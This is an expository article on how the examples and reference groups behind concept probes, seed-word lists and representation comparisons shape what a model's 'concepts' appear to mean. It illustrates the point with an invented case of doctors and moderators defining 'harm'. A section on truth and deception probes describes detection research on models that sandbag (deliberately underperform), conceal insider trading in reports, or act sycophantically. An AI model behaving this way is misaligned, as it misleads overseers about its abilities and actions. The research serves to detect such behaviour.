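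Jha and colleagues tested their translator, vec2vec, by checking how often a translated vector was closer to the vector for the same passage than to any of 8,191 others. Across 20 combinations of models, the rate was between 82% and 100%. For translation from a model called Granite to one called GTR, it was 99%. The best of several optimal-transport methods, a family that includes Gromov-Wasserstein matching, scored 0% on the same pair, even though those methods were given the candidate vectors. Optimal transport scored 100% on six combinations of models built on the same underlying network, BERT, but those vectors matched at least 99% of the time without any translation. Since vec2vec found a good translation where the other methods found none, a failed search doesn't by itself prove that two structures differ. For the colour-blind participants, there is some further evidence of a real difference,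 because the smallest sum was consistently higher between the two groups than within either.

The choice of texts still mattered. Jha and colleagues trained the translators on search queries and answers from Wikipedia, then tried them on hospital records. Granite to GTR fell from 99% to 60%, and GTR to a model called E5 fell from 84% to 1%. The translated E5 vectors still had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the correct ones, so they were probably in roughly the right region but too imprecise to distinguish one record from another. The emergency doctors in the invented case would care about differences between records, such as the one between a correct dose and a tenfold overdose.

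Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced these networks with a much simpler procedure:

1. Group each model's vectors into clusters and compute a table of similarities between the cluster centres.
2. Search for the one-to-one match between centres that makes the two tables agree best.
3. Use the matched centres as anchors and compute relative representations of all the vectors.
4. Pair each vector from one model with the average of its nearest neighbours from the other, and fit a rotation to these pairs by the Procrustes method.
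5. Apply the rotation, find new neighbours and fit again, usually 50 to 100 times.

Dar reports results as good as vec2vec's or better, using an ordinary processor and about 60,000 passages instead of two million. The procedure creates its own anchors and pairs, so nobody has to supply them. But it assumes that the clusters are themes that recur in both collections. If one collection contained only the doctors' case reports and the other only the moderators' posts, many themes would have no counterpart, and the search would still match their clusters' centres to something.

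Neither version translates people's concepts directly, because people don't produce a million vectors each. A team could translate an unfamiliar model's vectors into those of a familiar text model and search there for the word "harm". But the reference group would then be whoever wrote the familiar model's training text, as with CLIP.

### Do capable models converge on one structure?

Matching without pairs can work only if the two structures are alike. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models grow, their representations become more similar, even between models of images and models of text, because they are all approaching one statistical model of reality. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. If it were true, it might matter less whose examples a team used, since any good set would lead to the same structure.

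A common way to measure how similarly an image model and a language model organise concepts uses captioned photographs. Each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the image model are compared with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. With 1,024 photographs, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. Several similarity measures rise with the number of dimensions even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best result. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. To correct for both, they repeatedly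 shuffled the pairing between the two sets of representations, recomputed the final score each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced.

After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for measures of overall structure. Image and language models still agreed on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart nearby items are. Gromov-Wasserstein matching compares distances, so the corrected results give less reason to expect it to work between images and text than the original hypothesis did.

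Some matching between images and text is possible without paired examples. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025), Schnaus and colleagues matched image categories with their names using only the similarities within each model. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, report that accuracy reached 100% in the best case with ten categories, few enough for a computer to check all 3,628,800 possible matches. With a faster search, the method classified 51% of pictures correctly in a standard ten-category test, compared with 10% for guessing.

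The most recent evidence is mixed on whether more capable language models are more similar to image models. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that this link did not extend to newer models on the original test data, which were short, noisy captions from Wikipedia. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models and compared each model's score on a general knowledge test with its similarity to an image model. The correlation was 0.66 with detailed captions and 0.46 with the Wikipedia ones. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

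The similarity is modest. For one pair of recent models, the best score on the Wikipedia captions was 0.143, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With better captions, scores for some pairs rose above 0.3, while two models of the same kind, such as two language models, reached about 0.5. The measured convergence therefore depends partly on who wrote the captions and how carefully.

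Even complete convergence between models would not show what they had converged on. Ramidi and Scharp argue that a shared structure need not be a fundamental feature of reality. It could come from the algorithms that produce the representations, the way human brains process information, or the environments people live in on Earth, since people generated all the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity between models doesn't settle what their representations are about. Two models trained on the same public's captions could agree closely and share that public's blind spots. GPT-4's match with one group of colour judges and not the other would fit this explanation.

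### What people still have to choose

These methods don't tell the algorithm which human item goes with which model point. But in the colour study, people and models judged the same 93 colours, so the researchers knew the correct pairs. They withheld them from the search and then used them to check the matches. Without known pairs, a team could calculate how well two structures fit but not whether the match was right. For example, a match that swapped injury and recovery would fit perfectly.

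Someone also chooses which items to match. "Harm" can have a match only if it is among them, and under the rule that every item must distribute all its weight, it will then get a match even if the model has no such concept. The choice of people matters just as much. Participants in the colour study judged at most 162 pairs each, so the researchers could compare only groups. They estimate that matching one person's structure would take more than 4,000 judgements from that person. Until someone collects that many, researchers have to decide whose judgements to pool.

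A few known pairs may be a reasonable compromise, since one pair would be enough to distinguish injury from recovery in the three-item example. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation by Aho and colleagues of how children might learn words. A program had to match two new words with two new pictures by comparing them with concepts it already had. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83. Learning concepts in roughly the order children do worked better than learning them in random order, so the choice of examples matters even when only a few are needed.

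In the invented case, matching would be most useful for comparing the two groups. Doctors and moderators could each rate how different the texts are in each of the 1,770 pairs formed from the same 60 texts, and the team could see which group's structure is closer to the model's. If both groups' structures matched the model's text by text, the team would know that the two groups organise these cases alike. The groups could still disagree about which texts are harmful, because rating how different two texts are doesn't require judging whether either describes harm.

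## Defining one concept by labelled examples

Similarity ratings aren't enough to find "harm" itself. Someone has to sort texts into those that describe harm (positives) and those that don't (negatives), so the team can compute a concept direction that separates the two groups. The sorted texts are a *probe dataset*, and a simple classifier trained on a model's representations of them is a *probe*.

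### Two ways to compute a direction

The simplest method is averaging. If *p* is the average representation of the positives and *n* the average representation of the negatives, the concept direction is

*v* = *p* − *n*

A new text with representation *x* gets the score *v* · *x*. The team might count the text as harmful if its score is above the midpoint between the scores of *p* and *n*.

The other common method fits a flat boundary between the two groups. It looks for a vector *v* and a number *b* such that *v* · *x* + *b* is above zero for the positives and below zero for the negatives. The vector *v* is the boundary's *normal*, meaning it points at right angles to the boundary. Been Kim and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2018 as *concept activation vectors*. The boundary rarely separates the groups perfectly, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024)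 puts the typical accuracy at 80% to 95%.

The two methods can give different directions for the same examples. If both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, with covariance Σ, the best boundary has the normal Σ⁻¹(*p* − *n*), which gives less weight to features that vary a lot within each group. Suppose the two averages differ by 1 on each of two unrelated features, and the first feature has four times the variance of the second. Averaging gives both features equal weight, while the boundary's normal gives the first a quarter of the second's weight, so the cosine between the two directions is 0.86.

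### What the negatives decide

The negatives influence the formula as much as the positives do. If a team keeps the positives but changes the negatives so that their average goes from *n* to *n*′, the direction changes by *n* − *n*′, whatever the positives are.

In the invented case, suppose three numbers describe each text: how medical it is, how hostile it is, and how badly someone gets hurt. The doctors' harm reports average (1, 0, 1). Their negatives are safe treatments, such as the surgeon opening a chest, and average (1, 0, 0). The moderators' negatives are harmless posts, including the foul-mouthed quarrel between friends, and average (0, 0.5, 0). The team combines the doctors' harm reports with each set of negatives in turn, which gives two directions. It tests both on a typical safe treatment at (1, 0, 0) and a threat at (0, 1, 1), using the halfway point as the threshold.

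| Negatives | Direction | Safe treatment | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe treatments | (0, 0, 1) | Not harm | Harm |
| Harmless posts | (1, −0.5, 1) | Harm | Not harm |

With the harmless posts as negatives, both answers are wrong. This would happen even if the two groups agreed on the label of every text, because the doctors' reports differ from the harmless posts in being medical as well as in describing an injury. The formula doesn't separate the difference the team intended from the other one. Safe treatments work better as negatives because they differ from the harm reports only in the harm. The toxicity axis in Kim and Han's study had the same weakness as the second row, since it contrasted toxic comments with news articles.

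Nicolson and colleagues found a real example in a network they had trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Their concepts included signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels in a lesion. With random skin images as negatives, the vectors for these signs were only 50% to 65% accurate. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but the vector for regular vessels now resembled only the vector for irregular vessels. The researchers suspect this happened because both vectors used the same negatives. If those images showed no vessels, each vector would mostly separate "vessels" from "no vessels". To capture regularity, the negatives would have to show irregular vessels.

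Moving a representation along the vectors for irregular signs tended to raise the network's score for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still conclude that these results can't be interpreted, because there is little reason to think the vectors represent the concepts in their labels.

### One classifier, two sets of photographs

The best-known test of this dependence changed the whole probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied one image classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each of 32 concepts, they fitted one concept activation vector to each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

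They evaluated the vectors by *AUC*, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows three of the concepts and the average over all 32.

| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.267 |
| Box | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.086 |
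| Rock | 0.93 | 0.83 | −0.024 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.087 |

The paper's main text gives the average cosine as 0.078. By either figure, the two vectors for a concept were typically about 85 degrees apart. Two random directions in this 512-dimensional space would usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the vectors were only slightly more alike than chance.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried a method that labels single neurons, or individual coordinates, with the concept that best matches their activity. Of 123 neurons, about half received very different labels from the two collections (60 in the main text, 69 in the supplement). Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both concepts, so few of the differences can be explained by neurons that respond to two things. Explanations of the classifier's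 decisions also changed with the collection. The main concepts behind "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

The collections contain different kinds of images. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Each collection also came with its own labels, so switching collections changed both the images and the labelling. The classifier and the fitting method stayed the same, so neither can explain the differences in the results.

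### How two good directions can barely overlap

Two nearly unrelated vectors can both identify rocks, partly because each vector's AUC is measured on its own collection. If rocks in one collection usually appear beside water, a vector that partly detects water will do well there, even if it would do badly elsewhere.

Many directions can also carry information about the same concept. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on several datasets together. They then removed the probe's direction from the representations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions were orthogonal (their cosines were exactly zero), but each one separated truth from falsehood well on all the datasets. Training on another set of examples could easily lead to a different one of these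 directions.

The third reason is that plain cosine counts all parts of a vector equally, including parts that hardly affect any score. Ying and colleagues therefore use a weighted version, where Σ is the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(*v*, *w*) = *v*ᵀΣ*w* / (√(*v*ᵀΣ*v*) √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*))

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores that the two directions give to the test data. If *v* = (1, 3) and *w* = (1, −3), and the data have a variance of 1 along the first axis but 0.01 along the second, the plain cosine is −0.8, which suggests that the directions are nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is 0.83, because the directions disagree only on the second axis, where the data barely vary. In tests by Ying and colleagues, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

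The low cosines for the scene classifier may therefore exaggerate how differently the two vectors would sort the same photographs. The plain cosine still matters when a vector is used to change the model's behaviour, because adding *v* to a representation moves it along every component of *v*, including those in directions where real inputs hardly vary.

### Layers, associated concepts and position

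Even with a fixed set of examples, a vector can mean something different from its label. Nicolson and colleagues studied three ways this happens, mostly using a score called TCAV. To compute it, a researcher moves the representation of each image in a class slightly along the concept vector and calculates the share of images for which the model's score for that class rises.

The first problem is that a concept needs a separate vector in each layer. Let *f* be the computation that turns representations in one layer into those in a later one. A vector *v*₁ in the first layer and *v*₂ in the second have the same effect if, for every representation *a*,

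*f*(*a* + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*) + *v*₂

This works if *f* is linear, but real layers are not linear, so the same step shifts different inputs by different amounts. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation can hold only if *f* is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats exactly with every step of *v*₁, which they consider unlikely in practice. In a network trained on ImageNet, they could identify stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer they tested. Results from one late layer suggested that stripes make "tiger" more likely, while results from earlier layers suggested that stripes have no influence.

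They tested the second problem, *entanglement*, with artificial pictures of coloured shapes. When every combination of colour and shape was equally common in a network's training data, its vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When all red shapes were triangles and all triangles were red, the two vectors were almost the same. In an intermediate version, triangles were the only red shapes but also came in other colours. There, the TCAV score suggested that the network used redness to recognise striped triangles. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles, so the score probably reflected overlap between the "red" and "triangle" vectors rather than reliance on colour.

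The third problem is that the examples may all show the concept in the same position. If the stripes are always on the left of the picture, the vector may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors in several layers, checking that related concepts are related in the expected way, and plotting which parts of the image a vector depends on. These checks can reveal a bad set of examples, but someone must already know which concepts ought to be related.

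### Seed words and the people who choose them

Research on bias in word embeddings depends on chosen examples in the same way, but its examples are single words. Researchers represent a concept by a short list of *seed words*, such as "woman", "she" and "mother" for "female". In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers and traced where the words came from. Some papers used several sources. Seven extracted words from the texts under study, seven reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed them from psychology or other social sciences. In five, the researchers picked words by hand, and only two asked online crowds. The reference group was therefore often other researchers, who may have chosen the words for a different purpose.

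Some lists contained the prejudice they were meant to measure. One list for "ugliness" included "fat" and "wrinkled". A list for domestic work included "mom", so any link it showed between women and housework was partly circular.

The choice of word list also changed the results. Antoniak and Mimno used six published lists of words for "female" to measure how closely embeddings of book reviews linked women with unpleasant things. The results were similar across lists for reviews of romance novels but varied widely for reviews of history and biography. A scholar asking which kind of review portrays women more negatively could find a clear difference or none, depending on the list.

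The order of the examples matters only for some fitting methods. One method pairs the words in two lists, such as "man" with "woman" and "he" with "she", and looks for the main direction in which the members of each pair differ. Shuffling one list may pair "man" with "she", and their difference mixes gender with the difference between nouns and pronouns. After shuffling, gender no longer produced one dominant direction. For lists about social class, shuffling instead produced a direction that explained more of the variation than the intended pairs did. For lists of names, it made no significant difference. Shuffling doesn't affect the difference between the two lists' averages, because this equals the average of the paired differences however the words are paired.

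A year later, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiments from the paper's description because the original code was not public. They confirmed that results varied with the choice and pairing of seeds. Antoniak and Mimno had also found that a direction captures less of the variation when the two lists are similar to each other. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same pattern in Wikipedia and newspaper text, but it almost disappeared in the book reviews. A list that works in one collection of texts may therefore give different results in another.

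Models that represent words in context have the same problem. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) compared bias measures for language models such as BERT. The results depended on the seed words, the template sentences around them and which of the model's numbers the researchers used as the embedding. Many of the measures were incompatible with one another.

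### Truth and deception in language models

Researchers have more recently looked for truth and deception inside larger language models. Simple factual truth is a useful case because people rarely dispute the labels, so when two probes disagree, the most likely cause is the choice of examples.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, these probes were nearly perfect on similar sentences. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their scores were almost exactly backwards, with an AUC near 0. Perhaps they were detecting whether the city and the country belong together, which makes the original kind of sentence true and the negated kind false. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences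 worked on both kinds, so the effect of a narrow set of examples depends on the layer.

A probe for deception needs examples of a model being deceptive, and a common way to get them is to tell the model to be deceptive. The model receives the same factual statement twice, once after being told to act as an honest person and once after being told to act as a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which choices affect performance. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, the choice of factual statements 2.5%, and the layer 2.7%. The figures for the larger Llama 3.3 70B were similar.

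The items may still matter a lot. The factual statements were all short and fairly similar, while the instructions varied widely, and a factor that varies little can't explain much. The instructions also serve as labels, because they determine what counts as deception. Natarajan and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write many of them, partly from a 1991 list of types of deception that includes bluffing, evasion and white lies. Many of the examples that define "deception" here therefore depend partly on a model's interpretation of an academic classification.

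The evidence is mixed on whether different examples lead to the same direction. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. Probes for general knowledge questions worked on one another's datasets, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer well. Most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5. The title overstates this a little, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and orthogonal directions are 90 degrees apart.

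Ying and colleagues found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred much better among five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But these probes scored about 0.55, little better than guessing, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changes its answer to please a user. In the other, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, and the researchers label a true statement as the lie because it breaks the user's expectation. Other people might well label the false statement as the lie, so part of this failure comes from how the researchers labelled the examples.

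Some quite different kinds of examples do lead to a shared direction, so a probe trained on one kind can work on another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks how far wording alone could explain earlier results. A probe trained on comparisons of numbers had reached 97% accuracy on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier that saw only the wording scored 49%, no better than guessing. These studies all used open models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, not the strongest current systems.

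### Matching, mixing and filtering the examples

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. To measure the resemblance, they suggest retraining the classifier's last layer on the probe images and checking how well it reproduces the original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k was the better choice, though still far from ideal. This advice is harder to follow with language models, because their training text is enormous and companies rarely publish it. Following it could also favour one group over another. Public text probably contains many more online quarrels than hospital incident reports, so a matched dataset would look more like the moderators' examples than the doctors'.

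Another response is to train on several sets of examples at once, so that cues found in only one set carry less weight. Ying and colleagues got high scores on every dataset this way, including on both kinds of lying where the other probes had failed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that training on three datasets instead of one raised scores on a fourth by 23 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models, but by at most about 5 points in older GPT-2 models. Azizian and colleagues had less success. On a task left out of training, their probes still did much worse than probes trained on that task.

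These results conflict less than they seem to, because adding sets helps most with the kinds of case those sets contain. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples of every kind of lie on which they tested it. Azizian and colleagues also nearly matched the performance of specialised probes when they included the target task in the training mixture. A team that pooled the doctors' and moderators' examples would have no assurance that the resulting probe would work on, say, financial fraud.

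A stricter approach keeps only what the sets of examples share. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on other kinds. It scored 0.61 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They then divided the representations into 100 components and searched for the few that worked best on the new data. Trained on the same examples but using only about 14 components, the probe scored 0.83. The components the original probe relied on most seemed to reflect features specific to the role-play.

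That search needed labelled examples of sandbagging, which a team facing an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore also asked a language model to read examples of each component and judge which components looked general. This raised the score on reports that conceal insider trading from 0.71 to 0.88, but the score on sandbagging only from 0.61 to 0.66. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) restricts probes to directions that separate harmful from harmless characters played by a model, and also reports better transfer for deception and sycophancy. Both methods rely on a new judge, either the language model that rates the components or whoever writes the characters.

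The shared part may also be less useful than the specific parts for changing a model. Ying and colleagues found that pushing a model along directions specific to one kind of truth usually made it slightly better at favouring correct answers to factual questions, whereas pushing it along the general direction made it slightly worse. Natarajan and colleagues go further, advising organisations to decide which kinds of deception concern them and use a separate probe for each. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average AUC from 0.69 to 0.80, while the best single probe reached 0.72. The 0.80 is inflated, because they chose the probes by their results on the same test data.

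For "harm", filtering could remove part of what a group means by the word. Suppose the moderators' positives average (0, 1, 1) and their harmless posts average (0, 0.5, 0). Their direction is then (0, 0.5, 1), while the doctors' is (0, 0, 1). Keeping only the shared part removes hostility, which is an improvement if hostility is merely common in harmful posts, but a loss if the moderators consider a threat harmful even when nobody acts on it. The directions are the same in both cases, so the team would have to show the moderators hostile posts that hurt nobody and ask how they would label them.

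## Testing how far the map depends on the examples

The doctors and moderators in the invented case gave the team two different maps of "harm". To check whether the difference is just chance, the team can compare the gap between the groups with the spread within each group.

### Redrawing the examples and swapping the groups

Suppose 40 doctors and 40 moderators each write 20 short descriptions and label each one as harm or not harm. That gives 800 texts from each group. The team sets aside 200 of each group's texts for testing and keeps the other 600 as a pool of possible anchors. It then follows these steps, always with the same model, layer and similarity measure:

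1. Draw 300 anchors at random from one group's pool. Give each test text the label of the anchor it is most similar to.
2. Count how often these labels match the group's own labels on its own test texts.
3. Count how often they match the other group's labels on the other group's test texts.
4. Repeat with 20 random draws for each group.
5. Ask each group to label the other group's test texts, and score the maps again with these labels.

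Suppose each group's maps average 84 out of 100 on that group's own texts and 71 on the other group's, with a standard deviation of 2 points across the 20 draws. The drop of 13 points is 6.5 times the standard deviation, so an unlucky draw can't explain it. It matters that both groups' maps show the drop, because if only the doctors' maps did, the moderators' texts might simply be harder for any map to label.

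The 2 points are probably an underestimate of how much the score varies by chance, because any two draws of 300 from a pool of 600 share about half their anchors and so differ less than two fresh sets would. If the score behaved like a simple average, the standard deviation across fresh sets would be about 2.8 points. All the draws also come from the same 40 doctors. To estimate how much the score would vary with other doctors, the team has to redraw the doctors as well as their texts. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), which deals with models of brain activity, offers a method for resampling people and items together, so that the estimated uncertainty covers new people and new items.

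Using more examples reduces the spread. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured this for concept vectors whose negatives are random examples. They varied the number of negatives from 10 to 300 and computed 50 vectors at each size. Doubling the number of negatives roughly halved the variance of the vectors. The variance of TCAV scores often stopped falling, however, probably because a step along the vector affects some images so little that a tiny change in the vector reverses the effect. For TCAV, they recommend averaging several runs with a modest number of negatives in each.

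With enough anchors, even a one-point gap between the groups would be many times the spread, so the team should report the gap in points and also compare it with the spread.

### Separating the texts from the judges

The 13-point drop may have occurred because the doctors' anchors don't cover threats and online quarrels, or because the two groups judge the same texts differently. The extra labels from step 5 distinguish these explanations. The table gives invented results for the doctors' maps.

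| Test texts | Whose labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' | Doctors' | 84 |
| Moderators' | Doctors' | 74 |
| Moderators' | Moderators' | 71 |

The score falls by 10 points from the first row to the second, where only the texts change, and by another 3 from the second to the third, where only the labels change. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a drop in a model's performance in the same way. The 3-point gap that remains when both groups judge the same texts amounts to six texts out of 200, about the size of the spread between fresh sets of anchors. The doctors' maps fail on the moderators' texts mainly because the doctors' examples don't cover them. Adding some online posts to the anchors, with the doctors' own labels, would probably recover much of the loss. If the middle score had been 83, most of the drop would have come from the judges, and the team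 would have had to decide whose labels to follow.

The doctors and moderators could disagree often and still produce a gap of only 3 points. If they disagreed on 50 of the 200 texts, and the maps matched the doctors on 28 of these and the moderators on 22, the two scores would differ by six texts, or 3 points. The team should also measure how often the two groups disagree and compare that with how often two doctors disagree.

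If the groups can't label each other's texts, the team can compare them on the topics both cover. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which compares language models' answers with those of real consumers, gives each kind of case a weight proportional to *pq*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* and *q* are its shares in the two groups' data. Suppose 60% of the doctors' texts are about surgery, 30% about medication and 10% about self-harm, while 60% of the moderators' are about threats, 10% about medication and 30% about self-harm. Medication and self-harm then get half the weight each, and surgery and threats get none. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out 60% of each group's texts. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the difference in labelling isn't well defined where two sets of items don't overlap, so the team would need new labels to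 compare the groups on surgery or threats.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected toxicity ratings for 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Asian people. Three members of the group each post was about and three outsiders rated how toxic the post would be to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders labelled posts toxic more often overall, but they rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than members did.

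Some of this disagreement is probably ordinary variation between raters. If 30% of a group would call a post toxic, the majority votes of two random trios from that group will differ about a third of the time. The consistent differences in particular directions are better evidence of a group effect. Disagreement also depended on the items being rated. When the researchers added an invented conversation around each post, disagreement fell for posts about Asian and Black people and rose for the other six groups.

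### Scores that hide the dependence

As in the colour study, a correlation over all pairs of items can be high even if two maps agree on very little. Suppose the team measures the distances between 30 hospital reports and 30 online posts. In both maps, texts of the same kind are about 1 unit apart and texts of different kinds about 3 units apart. The distances otherwise vary at random, independently in each map, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between the maps is still 0.8, because both maps separate reports from posts and about half of the 1,770 pairs combine a report with a post.

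*Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) found the same problem with emotions. The similarities between videos correlated at 0.558 between people and Google's Gemini, but matching by structure alone paired only 2.36% of the videos correctly, though most of the matches were in the right broad category of emotion.

A high correlation can also hide differences between raters. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, four raters ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. But their median harm ratings for the prompts ranged from 2 to 4. If a monitor flagged everything rated 3 or above, how much it flagged would depend heavily on whose ratings it used.

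Retrieval tests are too easy if the wrong answers are very different from the right one. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the usual comparison of an image model's ten nearest neighbours with a language model's. The average overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 captioned pictures to choose from to 0.008 with 15 million. With few pictures, both models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions, the image model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

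*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, since a larger set brings the ten nearest neighbours closer to each item. But pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 when the set grew in the same way, so scale alone doesn't explain the fall. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between image and language models stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found in small sets may be agreement about broad categories. A test of the doctors' map should include close pairs, such as a correct dose and a tenfold overdose, or a joking insult and a threat.

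Having several people describe each event also helps. A single description adds noise, and *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that this noise can change which model looks best. With one caption per item, a small sentence encoder matched image models better than every seven-billion-parameter language model in the study. After a correction for the noise, the encoder fell behind the Pythia models on one of the two datasets.

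A very flexible map can score well even when the model has learned nothing relevant. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines tests of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Such a test uses a map to choose part of the network's internal state, copies that part from one input to another, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, the maps scored 100% on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. A team can check for this problem by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of its model. If the untrained copy scores nearly as well, the trained model's score is weak evidence of what it has learned.

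### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Even a map that can only rotate and stretch a space may be too flexible for some purposes. Researchers often fit such maps from several models to human judgements and conclude that the model that predicts them best is the most humanlike. Avitan and Golan (October 2025) tested this reasoning in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* by simulating participants whose answers came from a known model.

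They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million odd-one-out choices from THINGS, using the same general kind of map as Muttenthaler and colleagues. They then generated artificial answers from one fitted model and made these answers as variable as people's. Next, they fitted all 20 models to the artificial answers from scratch and checked whether the model that had produced the answers predicted new ones best. They repeated this with each model as the source and 30 random samples of questions for each, which made 600 simulations at each dataset size.

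With a few thousand answers, the model that had produced them ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. That figure was below 50% with 100,000 answers and below 80% with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, and one version of CLIP often ranked first when another model had produced the answers. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. Models were harder to identify if fitting had changed their geometry a great deal, or if their fitted representations varied along many dimensions.

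Less flexible maps made the true source easier to identify but predicted human choices less well. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing questions on which the models disagree, and limiting what the map can change. They also note that real comparisons are harder than their simulations, because the human mind that produces the answers is not among the candidates. Their exact percentages apply only to this task and these models. A team that only wants good predictions of the doctors' judgements can safely use a flexible map, but it can't conclude that the model already organised medical cases as doctors do before the fitting.

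The same check works for reference groups. The team can generate artificial labels from the doctors' map and test whether its analysis attributes them to the doctors rather than the moderators. If the analysis often gets this wrong, its comparison of the real groups isn't reliable.

### Changing the reference model

Some studies compare every model with one reference model, and researchers can also vary which model they choose. Li, Ma and colleagues used this method in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026). They trained several *world models*, networks that predict how an environment will change after an action, on five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze or pushing an object. The world models received their visual input from different image networks, most of them vision transformers and one an older type called ResNet. The reference was the world model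 that planned best, and the researchers scored each of the others by the share of nearest neighbours it had in common with the reference.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with two other reference models. The scores changed, and so did some rankings among the transformer-based models. But those models still resembled one another, and in most environments the ResNet-based model still resembled them least. This division is therefore more reliable than the exact ranking of the transformer-based models.

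All three references used transformers, so this was a fairly mild test. Replacing emergency doctors with surgeons would be a similarly mild one. A map that stayed the same after that change might still differ if the team replaced the doctors with moderators.

### Letting people check the result

Two tools from 2026 include people's judgements in the checking. The first shows people the examples behind each concept. It builds on *concept bottleneck models*, which predict which concepts apply to an input and then use only those concepts to produce an answer. A user can see that such a model detected "grey hair" but not what it classifies as grey hair.

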